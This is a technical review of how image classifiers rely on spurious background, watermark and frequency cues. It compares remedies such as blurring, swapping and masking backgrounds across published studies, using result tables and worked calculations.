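Editing only the training images gave the worst result in the table. On Mixed-Rand, the network trained on black backgrounds scored 35.9%, compared with 53.6% for the network trained on original pictures. Removing backgrounds from training made the classifier worse at handling misleading ones, because it never learned to ignore them. It still had a BG-gap of 12 points, even though its training images were supposed to have no backgrounds. One likely reason is that some training cut-outs kept pieces of the scene, since Xiao and colleagues checked the outlines by hand only in the test set.

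Blurring only the training backgrounds should cause less trouble than blacking them out, since a blurred lake looks more like a sharp one than a black background does. It still carries the same kind of risk, because details such as ripples and leaves would first appear when the classifier is in use. Training on both sharp and blurred copies would reduce that risk, but every sharp copy would restore the original cue at full strength.

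### Test-time edits on Waterbirds

Waterbirds can also help separate the two effects, because losing the cue should hurt some groups and help others. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds test images after filling everything outside the main segments with the image mean, which is close to what an extremely wide blur leaves. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while average accuracy barely changed (84.7% to 84.1%). When the model was given only the background, worst-group accuracy was 30.3%.

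Accuracy fell by 8.9 points in each of the two groups where bird and background agree. In the two groups where they disagree, it rose by 7.6 and 7.1 points. Let c be the effect of losing the cue, which hurts the first two groups and helps the other two, and let u be the cost of unfamiliar input, which hurts all four. If the effects simply add up, then

c + u = 8.9 and c − u ≈ 7.4,

which gives c ≈ 8.1 points and u ≈ 0.8. On this rough reckoning, the model lost very little to the strangeness of the edit. Ordinary classifiers may lose more, because this model already works with separate segments of a picture and a cut-out bird is less of a novelty to it. The masks also came from the segments that the model itself had kept, so an independent mask might give different figures.

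Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, edited test images for CLIP. CLIP classifies a bird by comparing the image with two captions, "A photo of a waterbird" and "A photo of a landbird", and choosing the closer one. Wu and Cai located the bird with a detector, traced it with a segmentation model and changed only the rest of the image. Their method adjusts the background until it is equally similar to both captions, to within 0.001, and then puts the bird back. They compared this method with simpler backgrounds.

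| Background at test time | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Masked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Filled with Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Random noisy background, bird repainted on top | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Adjusted to match both captions equally | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Filling the background with noise destroyed the scene, yet worst-group accuracy was lower than with no edit. The other random noisy background, described in similar terms, scored 30 points higher, so the result of a test-time edit can depend heavily on the details of the fill. The noise-filled row also needs some caution, because Wu and Cai report a gap of 18.3 points between its average and worst-group accuracy, while the two accuracies differ by 26.3.

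The last row suggests why blurring may work poorly on such a model. A background that looks empty to a person can still lie closer to one caption than to the other. A blurred lake is blue and smooth, so CLIP may well place it closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird". Wu and Cai's method measures this bias toward one caption and cancels it. On two smaller versions of CLIP, the method raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 to 11 points but lowered average accuracy by 5 points on one and 8 on the other.

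### Larger patches in a vision transformer

Coarsening can also happen inside the network. A vision transformer turns each square patch of a picture into a list of numbers, called a token, and all the tokens exchange information. Many versions add a class token, which summarizes the picture and is used to predict the label. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that these networks use background patches as shortcuts for representing the whole picture.

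Point-in-Box is the share of test images in which the patch whose final token is most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the object. A standard ResNet scored 68.4% on this measure, and a standard vision transformer scored 42.7%.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the large number of background patches was responsible for the reliance on background by training a transformer with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16. The larger patches merged small pieces of background and reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

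Larger patches coarsen the object as well as the background, so these results may not show that a coarser view moves a classifier's reliance from the background to the object. A 16-pixel patch in three colours holds 768 values, the same as the length of a token in the usual ViT-Base design. A 28-pixel patch holds 2,352 values, which the first layer has to compress to about a third. This compression affects the bird's beak as much as the water, and may account for some of the lost accuracy. Each larger patch also covers more of the picture, so some of the rise in Point-in-Box could come from geometry alone, depending on how one counts a patch that straddles the edge of the box.

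A more basic objection, from the same study, is that the network relied very little on the pixels under its highest scores. When Shi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches from test images, accuracy didn't fall even with more than half of the patches gone, and in one case it rose by 1.2 points. Removing the lowest-scoring patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60%.

Their own explanation accounts for this. Information about the object spreads into background tokens as it passes through the layers, so a token over the sky can carry evidence about the bird. A high score shows where the network stores its summary of the evidence, which may be far from the pixels that supplied it. The change from 0.44 to 0.52 therefore does not show that reliance on backgrounds fell. Measuring that would require changing the backgrounds and checking whether the transformer with larger patches responds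 less.

Another of their experiments supports this caution. They kept patch size fixed and restricted how far tokens could exchange information. When they applied the restriction to every layer of a smaller transformer, Point-in-Box rose from 50.1 to 59.8 and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The input pixels were the same in both cases, so the network's high scores moved towards the object without any coarsening of the background.

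### Sharp centre, coarse surroundings

Human eyes see fine detail only near the point of gaze. Foveated models imitate this by keeping one part of the image sharp and the rest coarse. If the object occupies the sharp part, the effect is close to blurring the background during both training and use.

Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, trained 80 networks to recognise 20 types of scene, such as oceans, kitchens and forest paths. One group of networks saw pictures that grew blurrier towards the edges, a second saw pictures whose edges turned into scrambled texture, a third saw pictures with the same blur everywhere, and a reference group saw nearly undistorted pictures. They set the distortion strengths so that the three distorted versions were about equally similar to the reference by a standard measure of image quality. They tested each network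 on the kind of picture it had trained on.

Because the label was the scene itself, these networks resemble audit classifiers for background type. The networks with scrambled edges performed about as well as the reference group, and those with either kind of blur did worse. Yet scrambling had changed the pixels more, with a mean squared error of 977 compared with 507 for the blurred edges. A scrambled forest still has the fine texture of leaves, which a blur removes. How damaged a background looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can still classify the scene.

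Both foveated designs also relied more on the centre of the picture than the uniform ones did, which would help on a dataset where objects sit in the middle. But this is a preference for a position, so it wouldn't help with a bird near the edge of the frame, which would be blurred while the water in the centre stayed sharp. Deza and Konkle's task had no separate object and no misleading background, so their results can't show whether a coarse periphery weakens a spurious cue.

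Kriuk and Sobhy (2026), in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, chose the sharp region separately for each picture. They first ran a vision transformer on a version 224 pixels wide, divided into 256 cells. They then replaced the 64 cells that received the most attention from the class token with versions from a 448-pixel copy, and the same network classified the mixture. They tested this on five datasets whose classes differ in small details, including two of birds.

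Choosing cells by attention beat choosing them at random by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and by up to 4.2 points on the smallest objects. The foveated network used 56% as much computation as a network that had the same kind of training but processed every cell at high resolution, with no detectable difference in accuracy on four of the five collections. Kriuk and Sobhy conclude that foveation saves computation but doesn't improve accuracy.

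Three quarters of the cells could stay coarse with little or no loss of accuracy. The network may not have used fine background detail, or it may equally have used the coarse background, which at 224 pixels still shows ripples and foliage clearly. The study's measurements of accuracy and computation can't distinguish these explanations. One of its datasets, CUB-200-2011, supplied the birds for Waterbirds, so it would be fairly easy to run the same network on Waterbirds and find out. If the network attended to the water there, the method would sharpen the spurious cue.

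### Removing the background altogether

Besides marking where to blur, a mask can be used to train separate networks on the object and the background, as Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) did in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*. They separated each picture the same way in training and at test time, using a detector to find the object from a short text prompt and a segmentation model to trace it.

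One of their datasets was Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed has its own typical backgrounds in training, and these pairings change in the test set. A network that saw whole pictures scored 99.9% on held-out pictures with the training backgrounds and 38.7% on the test set. The network that saw only the dog scored 95.4% on the test set, and the one that saw only the background scored 2.4%. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the test backgrounds had consistently been paired with a different breed in training.

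In single runs with a ResNet50, accuracy on Spawrious was 48.6% for whole pictures, 91.7% for pictures cropped to the dog's bounding box and 94.4% when the remaining background was also masked out. The crop left the background inside the box sharp, so most of the improvement came from showing less background and a larger dog, whereas a blur leaves the background's area unchanged. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that a cue becomes more available when it covers more of the picture, although the crop also shows the network the dog in more detail.

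The choice of pre-trained weights mattered almost as much as the remedy. The same ResNet50 scored 87.3% on whole pictures when it started from a different set of weights. A study of background blur would have to hold the pre-training fixed, because a gain from better weights could easily look like an effect of the blur.

Masking can also lower accuracy, depending on how the masks are made. On Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes of objects that usually appear in typical surroundings, the object-only network scored 98.0% with human-made masks and 94.2% with automatic ones, compared with 97.3% for whole pictures. The background can also be legitimate evidence. On a collection of fungi, Janouskova and colleagues raised accuracy from 44.0% to 46.7% by adding the background network's prediction to the object network's. Blurring or masking the background would discard information about the species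 that the habitat provides.

### Why a swap differs from a blur

The difference between swapping and blurring is easy to state for Waterbirds. Let p be the share of training images in which the background agrees with the bird, and let q be the probability that a reader can correctly tell water from land in the edited background. If the reader's mistakes are equally common for water and land and have nothing to do with the bird, a rule that uses only the background labels the bird correctly with probability

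pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

The rule becomes useless if either p or q equals one half. A swap brings p to one half and leaves q close to 1, while a blur lowers q and leaves p at 0.95. If a reader can still tell water from land 90% of the time after a blur, the background-only rule gets 86% of the training images right, compared with 95% before. At q = 75%, it gets 72.5% right. A blur removes the incentive to use the background only if it makes the two scenes indistinguishable, which usually doesn't happen because a lake and a forest differ in mean colour.

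Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, shows that swapping backgrounds can work with little information about the cue. They tested one version that drew each new background at random from the whole collection and another that used records of which backgrounds showed water to draw equally from both types. When no training images had mismatched birds and backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 91.7% with random draws and 92.2% with the recorded types. The best competing method, which used exact outlines of every bird, reached 79.1%.

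AutoBackSwap uses a generative network to fill the hole that the original bird leaves in a borrowed background. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points, presumably because the crude, blurry patch was no longer tied to the kind of bird being classified.

The benefit varied on other datasets. On a new benchmark of vehicles in misleading surroundings, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 87.2% with AutoBackSwap using a learned detector, and 90.1% with AutoBackSwap using exact masks. On Spawrious, AutoBackSwap scored 38 points higher than ordinary training in one setting but gave no improvement in the easiest one, where ordinary training already scored 89%.

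Roder and Schweighofer also resized, moved and rotated the objects before pasting them, which improved their results further, so not all of the gain comes from breaking the link with the background. Those changes weaken any link between the label and an object's size or position. Blurring the background would leave any such link intact. A fair comparison of blurring and swapping would have to treat the objects identically in both.

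Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose distortions that need no mask: blending pairs of training images, pasting patches of one image into another and randomly altering colours. When the training set had no images that broke the pairing of bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 15.9%, less than half that of ordinary training. They suspect that the distortions strengthened the bias towards backgrounds but didn't test this. Whatever the cause, distorting whole training images isn't a reliable way to make a classifier rely on the bird.

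Swapping backgrounds in training can lower accuracy when the background is useful. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand had almost no BG-gap, scoring 71.3% with backgrounds of the right class and 71.5% with random ones. On unedited photographs it scored 73.2%, nearly 13 points below the network with ordinary training. That loss matters if backgrounds go with objects in deployment as they did in the original training photographs.

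In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) swapped backgrounds before the network learned the task. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds, recorded the output of a model such as CLIP for each version and averaged the results. They then retrained the model to produce that average for the object on any background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%, even when the later bird training included no birds on mismatched backgrounds. The method worked with rough object masks, even bounding boxes.

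Blurring averages within a single background, so a blurred lake keeps its colour. Their method instead averages a model's outputs over many random backgrounds, which leaves roughly the same background effect for every object. The part specific to any one background shrinks in proportion to the number of backgrounds.

Zaazou and Thomas also found that a remedy that works on pasted pictures can fail on real photographs. When they replaced the averaged outputs with two arbitrary targets, one for each class, the model still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on a synthetic task, but on real photographs worst-group accuracy fell as low as 11.7%. The model had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost most of its information about the objects.

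## What do classifiers use when one cue is weakened?

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. A simple two-class logistic classifier shows why weakening one feature can strengthen others. It adds up weighted features, and its margin m is the total score in favour of the right class. During training, each image pushes up the weight of every feature that points to the right class, with a strength proportional to

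σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

If a sharp lake gives an image a margin of 3, this factor is 0.047. If blurring the lake cuts the margin to 1, the factor rises to 0.27, nearly six times as large. This strengthens the training signal for everything in the picture that goes with the label, such as the colour of the water, a boat or the bird's beak. The effect is largest for features that are both highly available and predictive.

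The classifier should therefore come to rely on the bird if the bird is the easiest predictive feature left. Otherwise, it should shift at least partly to another cue. A shift to the bird is fairly likely on Waterbirds, but ordinary photographs contain more cues that the classifier could use instead.

Most research on this question uses interventions other than background blurring, such as rebalancing the training data, altering textures or penalising attention to part of a picture. The results can show that relocation happens, but not how often blurring causes it.

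### Two planted cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset with two spurious cues in every picture, the background and a second object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The researchers pasted each car onto the centre of a town or country scene and put the second object to its right. Fire hydrants and stop signs count as urban objects, and cows, horses and sheep as country ones.

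Each cue agrees with the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the other. Both agree in 90.25% of images, exactly one disagrees in 9.5%, and both disagree in 0.25%, which is 20 images. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

Li and colleagues averaged test accuracy across the combinations, weighting each by how common it was in training. They then measured how far accuracy fell below that average when only the background was misleading, when only the object was, and when both were. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the last case and reveal little about each cue separately.

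A ResNet50 with ordinary training had a weighted accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when the background was misleading, 11.2 when the object was, and 69.2 when both were. When only one cue was misleading, the other was usually enough to keep the prediction correct.

Many remedies reduced one of the two single-cue drops and increased the other. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the object drop from 11.2 to 4.8 points but tripled the background drop to 45.0. Group DRO did the same when it had labels for only one cue. With background labels, the background drop fell to 4.2 points and the object drop rose to 26.9. With object labels, the object drop nearly disappeared and the background drop rose to 31.4.

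EIIL uses a briefly trained network to guess which images contain a spurious cue, and its effects reversed when that network was trained for two passes through the data instead of one. After one pass, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Using this network, EIIL reduced the background drop but increased the object drop. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and EIIL increased the background drop but reduced the object drop.

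### Did reliance grow, or did it become visible?

Li and colleagues interpret a larger drop as greater reliance, but Alavi's linear model gives a reason to doubt this. The object drop is measured on images whose background agrees with the car, so a remedy that neutralises the background can increase the drop even if the network relies on the object no more than before.

The published figures allow a rough check. For ordinary training, they imply an accuracy of 99.2% when both cues match the car, 82.3% when only the background does not match, 86.4% when only the object does not match, and 28.4% when neither matches. A mismatched background therefore lowers accuracy by 16.9 points when the object matches and by 58.0 points when it does not, or 37 points on average. The last two columns of the table give this average reduction for each cue. A negative drop means accuracy was above the weighted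 average.

| Training method | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead | Average cost of background | Average cost of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 37 | 33 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 | 65 | 25 |
| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 | 13 | 34 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 | 33 | 18 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 18 | 40 |
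| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 | 44 | 13 |
| Subsampling, background labels | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 0 | 38 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 | 64 | 1 |

By this measure, CutMix and subsampling with object labels both clearly moved reliance to the background. Subsampling discards training images until the labelled groups are equal in size. Group DRO increased the measured effect of the other cue by only about 7 points. One-pass EIIL left the measured effect of the object almost unchanged, although the published object drop had more than doubled. With EIIL, the network had probably relied on the object already, and the background had masked that reliance.

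These averages are only a rough guide to reliance because accuracy can't rise above 100%, but they suggest that classifiers fell back more readily on the background than on the object. When subsampling neutralised the object, the average drop in accuracy from a misleading background grew by 27 points, but when it neutralised the background, the drop from a misleading object grew by about 5. The background covers far more of the picture, which fits the earlier finding that larger cues are more available.

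Subsampling also makes the cars harder to learn. Only 200 training images of each car type have a mismatched object, so subsampling to four equal groups leaves 800 of the original 8,000 images. Balancing both cues at once would leave 80 images, and weighted accuracy fell to 71.1% when Li and colleagues tried it.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because the images came from carton factories' websites. The validation images of cartons lack the watermark, and a ResNet50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

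ImageNet-W was built to measure reliance on the watermark, and has a half-transparent line of Chinese characters printed across every validation image. The ResNet50's accuracy on it fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes but rose by 40 points on cartons. English text lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, so the look of the watermark mattered as well as its presence.

They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 on edited images and measured how much the model relied on three cues. They tested backgrounds with the BG-gap from ImageNet-9 and textures with images repainted in the style of artworks.

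| Edit to training images | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss from repainting | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures repainted | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds swapped | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the cue it targeted. Li and colleagues argue that repainting textures and swapping backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark because both edits leave it visible or make it stand out more. This explanation is plausible. A watermark that crosses the object would also stay sharp if someone blurred only the background.

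The increases are small. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three images. Over the whole dataset, swapping backgrounds slightly reduced the watermark's effect. Retraining only the last layer may have limited how much the classifier could shift its reliance to other cues, since the features from earlier layers stayed the same.

### Treating several cues at once

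Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a separate image edit and a separate last layer for each known cue. On UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. Another small classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles and uses that estimate to weight the outputs of the last layers. Edits for different cues can conflict. For example, repainting textures can make a watermark more prominent. Keeping the layers separate avoids training a single layer on conflicting edits.

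On UrbanCars, this reduced the drops to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, with a weighted accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it reduced the loss from the watermark to 6.2 points and the BG-gap to 3.8. The method doesn't require labels showing which images contain a cue, but someone has to know what the cues are and how to edit them, so it doesn't protect against unknown cues.

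Alavi later tested different methods on UrbanCars and measured reliance more directly, as the share of predictions that change after an exact swap of one cue. Such swaps are easy in UrbanCars because the car, object and background are separate layers. Wang and Lu also used these layers to create pairs of images that differ in one cue, with the car's position and size unchanged.

With ordinary training, swapping the background changed 22.9% of predictions and swapping the object changed 18.0%. Both rates were lower in all seven other configurations for which Alavi reports them, though sometimes only slightly, as with EIIL (21.2% and 17.2%). ShortcutProbe reduced the rates to 5.6% and 3.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%. Alavi's own method, Peel, which uses a hand-made list, reduced them to 1.0% and 0.3%, with a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%.

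None of these configurations moved reliance from one planted cue to the other, so weakening one cue doesn't always make a classifier rely more on the other. A method called Sebra may be an exception, because its object drop was 14.8 points, compared with 10.1 for ordinary training. But its results varied widely between runs, and Alavi gives no swap rates for it. Swapping the two planted cues also can't show whether reliance moved to something else, such as the colour of the car.

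### From one set of frequencies to another

A classifier's reliance can also move between spatial frequencies within the same pixels. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied this with dominant frequency maps in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* To make a map for zebras, they deleted one frequency at a time from zebra pictures, recorded how much a trained network's loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose deletion raised it most. They then kept only those frequencies in all their test images, which came from ten ImageNet classes.

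The true-positive rate is the share of filtered zebra pictures that the network still labels "zebra". A high rate shows that a few frequencies are enough to recognise the class. The false-positive rate is the share of filtered pictures from other classes that the network labels "zebra". If that is also high, the same frequencies lead the network to mislabel other classes as zebras. Wang and colleagues regard a class as having a frequency shortcut when both rates are high.

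The study compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 to training with three kinds of augmentation, which randomly edits the training images. AutoAugment applies combinations of standard edits, AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, and texture repainting replaces surface texture while keeping shapes. Each table cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
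|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% / 11.8% | 54% / 18.9% | 80% / 3.6% |
| AutoAugment | 26% / 0.9% | 18% / 6.2% | 22% / 0.7% |
| AugMix | 16% / 0.7% | 88% / 24.4% | 34% / 2.7% |
| Texture repainting | 6% / 0.2% | 6% / 6.2% | 98% / 54.7% |

AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Texture repainting weakened both shortcuts but created one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. AutoAugment lowered both rates for all three classes and produced no strong shortcut in the other seven classes, but accuracy on unfiltered images fell from 92% to 86%.

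These rates are indirect evidence of reliance. A picture stripped of 95% of its frequencies looks strange, but the network must still assign it to one of ten classes. A high false-positive rate may partly reflect which class the network tends to assign to strange pictures. Each trained network also has its own map, so both the network and the filter differ in the comparison.

In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered only the low frequencies of training images, choosing changes that raised the network's loss. The average false-positive rate over the ten classes rose from 4.1% to 6.8%. They conclude that the network used more shortcuts, possibly in the unaltered high frequencies.

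The true-positive rate, however, fell from 28.6% to 26.5%. He and colleagues count a rise in either rate as a sign of greater shortcut use, so the two results conflict, and neither shows which frequencies the network relied on instead. When they also deleted the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive, both rates fell below those for ordinary training, to 21.2% and 3.0%. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how reliable this measure is.

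Blurring does the reverse of their first edit, so if classifiers shift to relying on whatever an edit leaves intact, blurring a background should shift them towards broad colour and brightness. But this isn't inevitable. In one of Wang and colleagues' artificial datasets, networks learned fastest the class confined to the highest frequencies, because those frequencies distinguished it most clearly. What a network learns first depends on what separates the classes, so a sharp bird could still be easier to learn than a blurred lake.

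*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) presents a faster search that tests frequencies in groups. The search divides the spectrum into patches, draws many random sets containing 60% of them and keeps the sets that give the network the lowest loss. It then repeats this within those sets using smaller patches. Six rounds leave 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies. On ImageNet's thousand classes, this search took 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older one.

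Testing frequencies in groups matters because two frequencies can carry the same cue. Deleting only one then has little effect, so the old search could miss both. On the ten-class data, the new search found strong shortcuts, with true-positive rates of at least 60%, in six classes of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, compared with two for the old search.

This weakens part of the evidence for relocation. With the new search, ordinary training already gave true-positive rates of 76% for container ships and 98% for Siamese cats. The older study had reported rates of 88% and 98% after augmentation as evidence that shortcuts had worsened or appeared. Some of those shortcuts may have existed without augmentation. The new comparison doesn't include false-positive rates, so the jump in that rate from 3.6% to 54.7% for Siamese cats may still be real.

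On the full ImageNet data, both convolutional networks and transformers had frequency shortcuts. Networks usually did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes, even when the images were corrupted, as long as textures survived. They lost this advantage on sketches, and they did worse on the classes with shortcuts when tested on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The strongest shortcut was for window screens, whose fine mesh is a real feature of the object, so a frequency shortcut isn't always a spurious cue. The study didn't weaken any frequencies during training, so it shows which cues networks can use but not how their reliance shifts between cues.

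### Relying on what is missing

A classifier can also use the absence of a cue. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What is Missing?* with photographs of skin lesions. In the original collection, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. To make the link exact, they added an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

The network gave each image a "benign" score and a "malignant" score, and its answer depended on the difference between them. A patch could therefore favour "benign" either by raising the benign score or by lowering the malignant one. In the second case, the absence of a patch counted as evidence of malignancy.

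Hesse and colleagues first used a common remedy that penalises the influence of the patch on the correct score. Since only benign training images had patches, this penalty affected only the benign score. They then tried a version that penalised the patch's influence on both:

loss = classification error + λ(A_benign + A_malignant),

where each A is the estimated influence of the pixels inside the patch on that score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fair comparison, they doubled the weight on A_benign when it was the only penalty.

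| Training | Benign with patch | Benign without patch | Malignant without patch | Malignant with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on benign score | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

With the single penalty, average accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%, close to the 81% of a network trained without any patches. But adding a patch to malignant lesions cut accuracy on them from 88% to 17%. The network relied less on patches to recognise benign lesions, but it still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

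Penalising both scores raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches to 43%, and average accuracy on images without patches reached 81%, matching the patch-free network. A patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 45 points, so the results don't support a conclusion as strong as that of Hesse and colleagues, who take the match as a sign that they had removed the bias.

The second penalty helped more in some cases than in others. When only half of the training images had the bias, average accuracy on images with the patches reversed was 41% with no penalty, 46% with the single penalty and 64% with both. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the figures were 16%, 56% and 60%, so the second penalty added little.

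Networks trained on ordinary photographs also use the absence of a cue as evidence, though the effect may be smaller. Hesse and colleagues took many ImageNet pictures and found, for each one, the internal feature that contributed most to a ResNet-50's correct answer. They then pasted in patches that suppressed this feature, while preventing any feature from becoming more active. This changed 8.2% of the answers, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

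The skin-lesion experiment left the patches fully visible and changed only how the network could use them. Blurring changes the image itself, so a strong enough blur would make it hard to tell whether a small patch is present. Backgrounds are harder to hide because a blur can affect the two types unequally. Suppose it turns grey lakes into featureless areas but leaves forests recognisably green. A classifier could then identify water by the absence of green, without any recognisable feature of a lake.

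## Can the edit itself become a cue?

Blurring a background leaves a seam around the object and makes the image differ from any left sharp. The software that resizes and saves the file also leaves a faint pattern. If any of these differences correlates with the label in the training data, a classifier can use it instead of the original cue, such as a water background.

### The mask carries information

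Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and someone paints over the object in grey. The grey patch is on the same side as the object was, so a network trained on the edited pictures can still get every one right. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to explain a fault in a common test of attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a classifier's answer. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels, retrains the classifier and treats a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the scores are good. In the left-or-right task, accuracy wouldn't fall even if the scores were perfect.

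Let C be the label, M the mask and X′ the edited picture. Rong and colleagues split the information that X′ holds about the label as follows:

I(X′; C) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′).

The term I(C; X′ | M) is the information about the label that the pixels add once the mask is known, and I(C; M) is the information the mask provides by itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add once the edited picture is known. If the mask is plainly visible in the picture, that term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. With equal numbers of left and right objects, the grey patch provides one bit, which is all the information there is about the label, and the pixels add nothing.

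To see how large the effect could be, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Given images whose deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour, another small network identified the filled pixels with almost no errors.

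The 80% figure probably overstates how much an object's outline would reveal about its class when the background is blurred. The masks behind that figure came from a classifier already trained on the ten classes, so they may partly encode its predictions. The second result does apply to blurred backgrounds, because measuring local fine detail is enough to separate a sharp bird from a blurred forest. The border may vanish, though, where the scene was already smooth, as in open sky.

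Blurring the background can leave a halo around the bird. If the engineer blurs the whole picture and pastes the sharp bird back, the blurred pixels around it contain some of the bird's colour. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 8 pixels and a straight edge, the bird supplies half the colour just outside its outline, 16% at 8 pixels out and 2% at 16 pixels. Leaving the bird's pixels out of the blur's average avoids this.

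### True shape or an accident of collection

Some of what an outline shows is legitimate evidence. A pelican's bill and a sparrow's short body are features of the birds themselves, so a classifier that uses them will keep working on new photographs. A bird's size and position in the frame depend more on the photographer. The outline can also depend on the person or program that made the mask. If one annotator traced the waterbirds tightly and another left a margin around the landbirds, the width of the margin would predict the label.

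A swimming duck falls somewhere in between. The water hides its legs, so its outline ends in a nearly straight line, and a reader could infer water from that outline no matter how strongly the engineer blurred the lake.

Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, estimates how much the outlines reveal about the class. The engineer can then centre every mask, scale it to the same area and train again. The drop in accuracy is roughly the contribution of size and position. The remaining accuracy could come from real shape, waterlines or annotators' habits, and someone has to look at the masks to find out.

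To make the mask hard to see, Rong and colleagues replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, they solve the equations together. They then add a little noise. With this fill, the network used to detect filled pixels made many more mistakes, and the test of attribution methods became more consistent. Deleting the most important pixels first should rank the methods the same way as deleting the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed fill and 0.61 with the new one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same procedure to guard against leakage through the shape of the removed pixels.

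This works for scattered pixels because their remaining neighbours closely resemble them. An entire background has no neighbours left except the edge of the bird, and filling it from there would produce a smear at least as conspicuous as a blur. For backgrounds, it is more practical to weaken the link between mask and label, for example by giving every mask a random extra margin or by moving and resizing the objects, as Roder and Schweighofer did in their background swaps, although neither step hides distinctive outlines such as a duck's flat underside.

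### When a blank region looks like an object

An edit can also mislead a classifier that has never trained on edited pictures. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet pictures and gave them to an ordinary ResNet-50. The classifier labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. When they removed half of each picture at random, its predictions concentrated on a few classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which looks rather like a grid of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of useful pixels can't be the main explanation.

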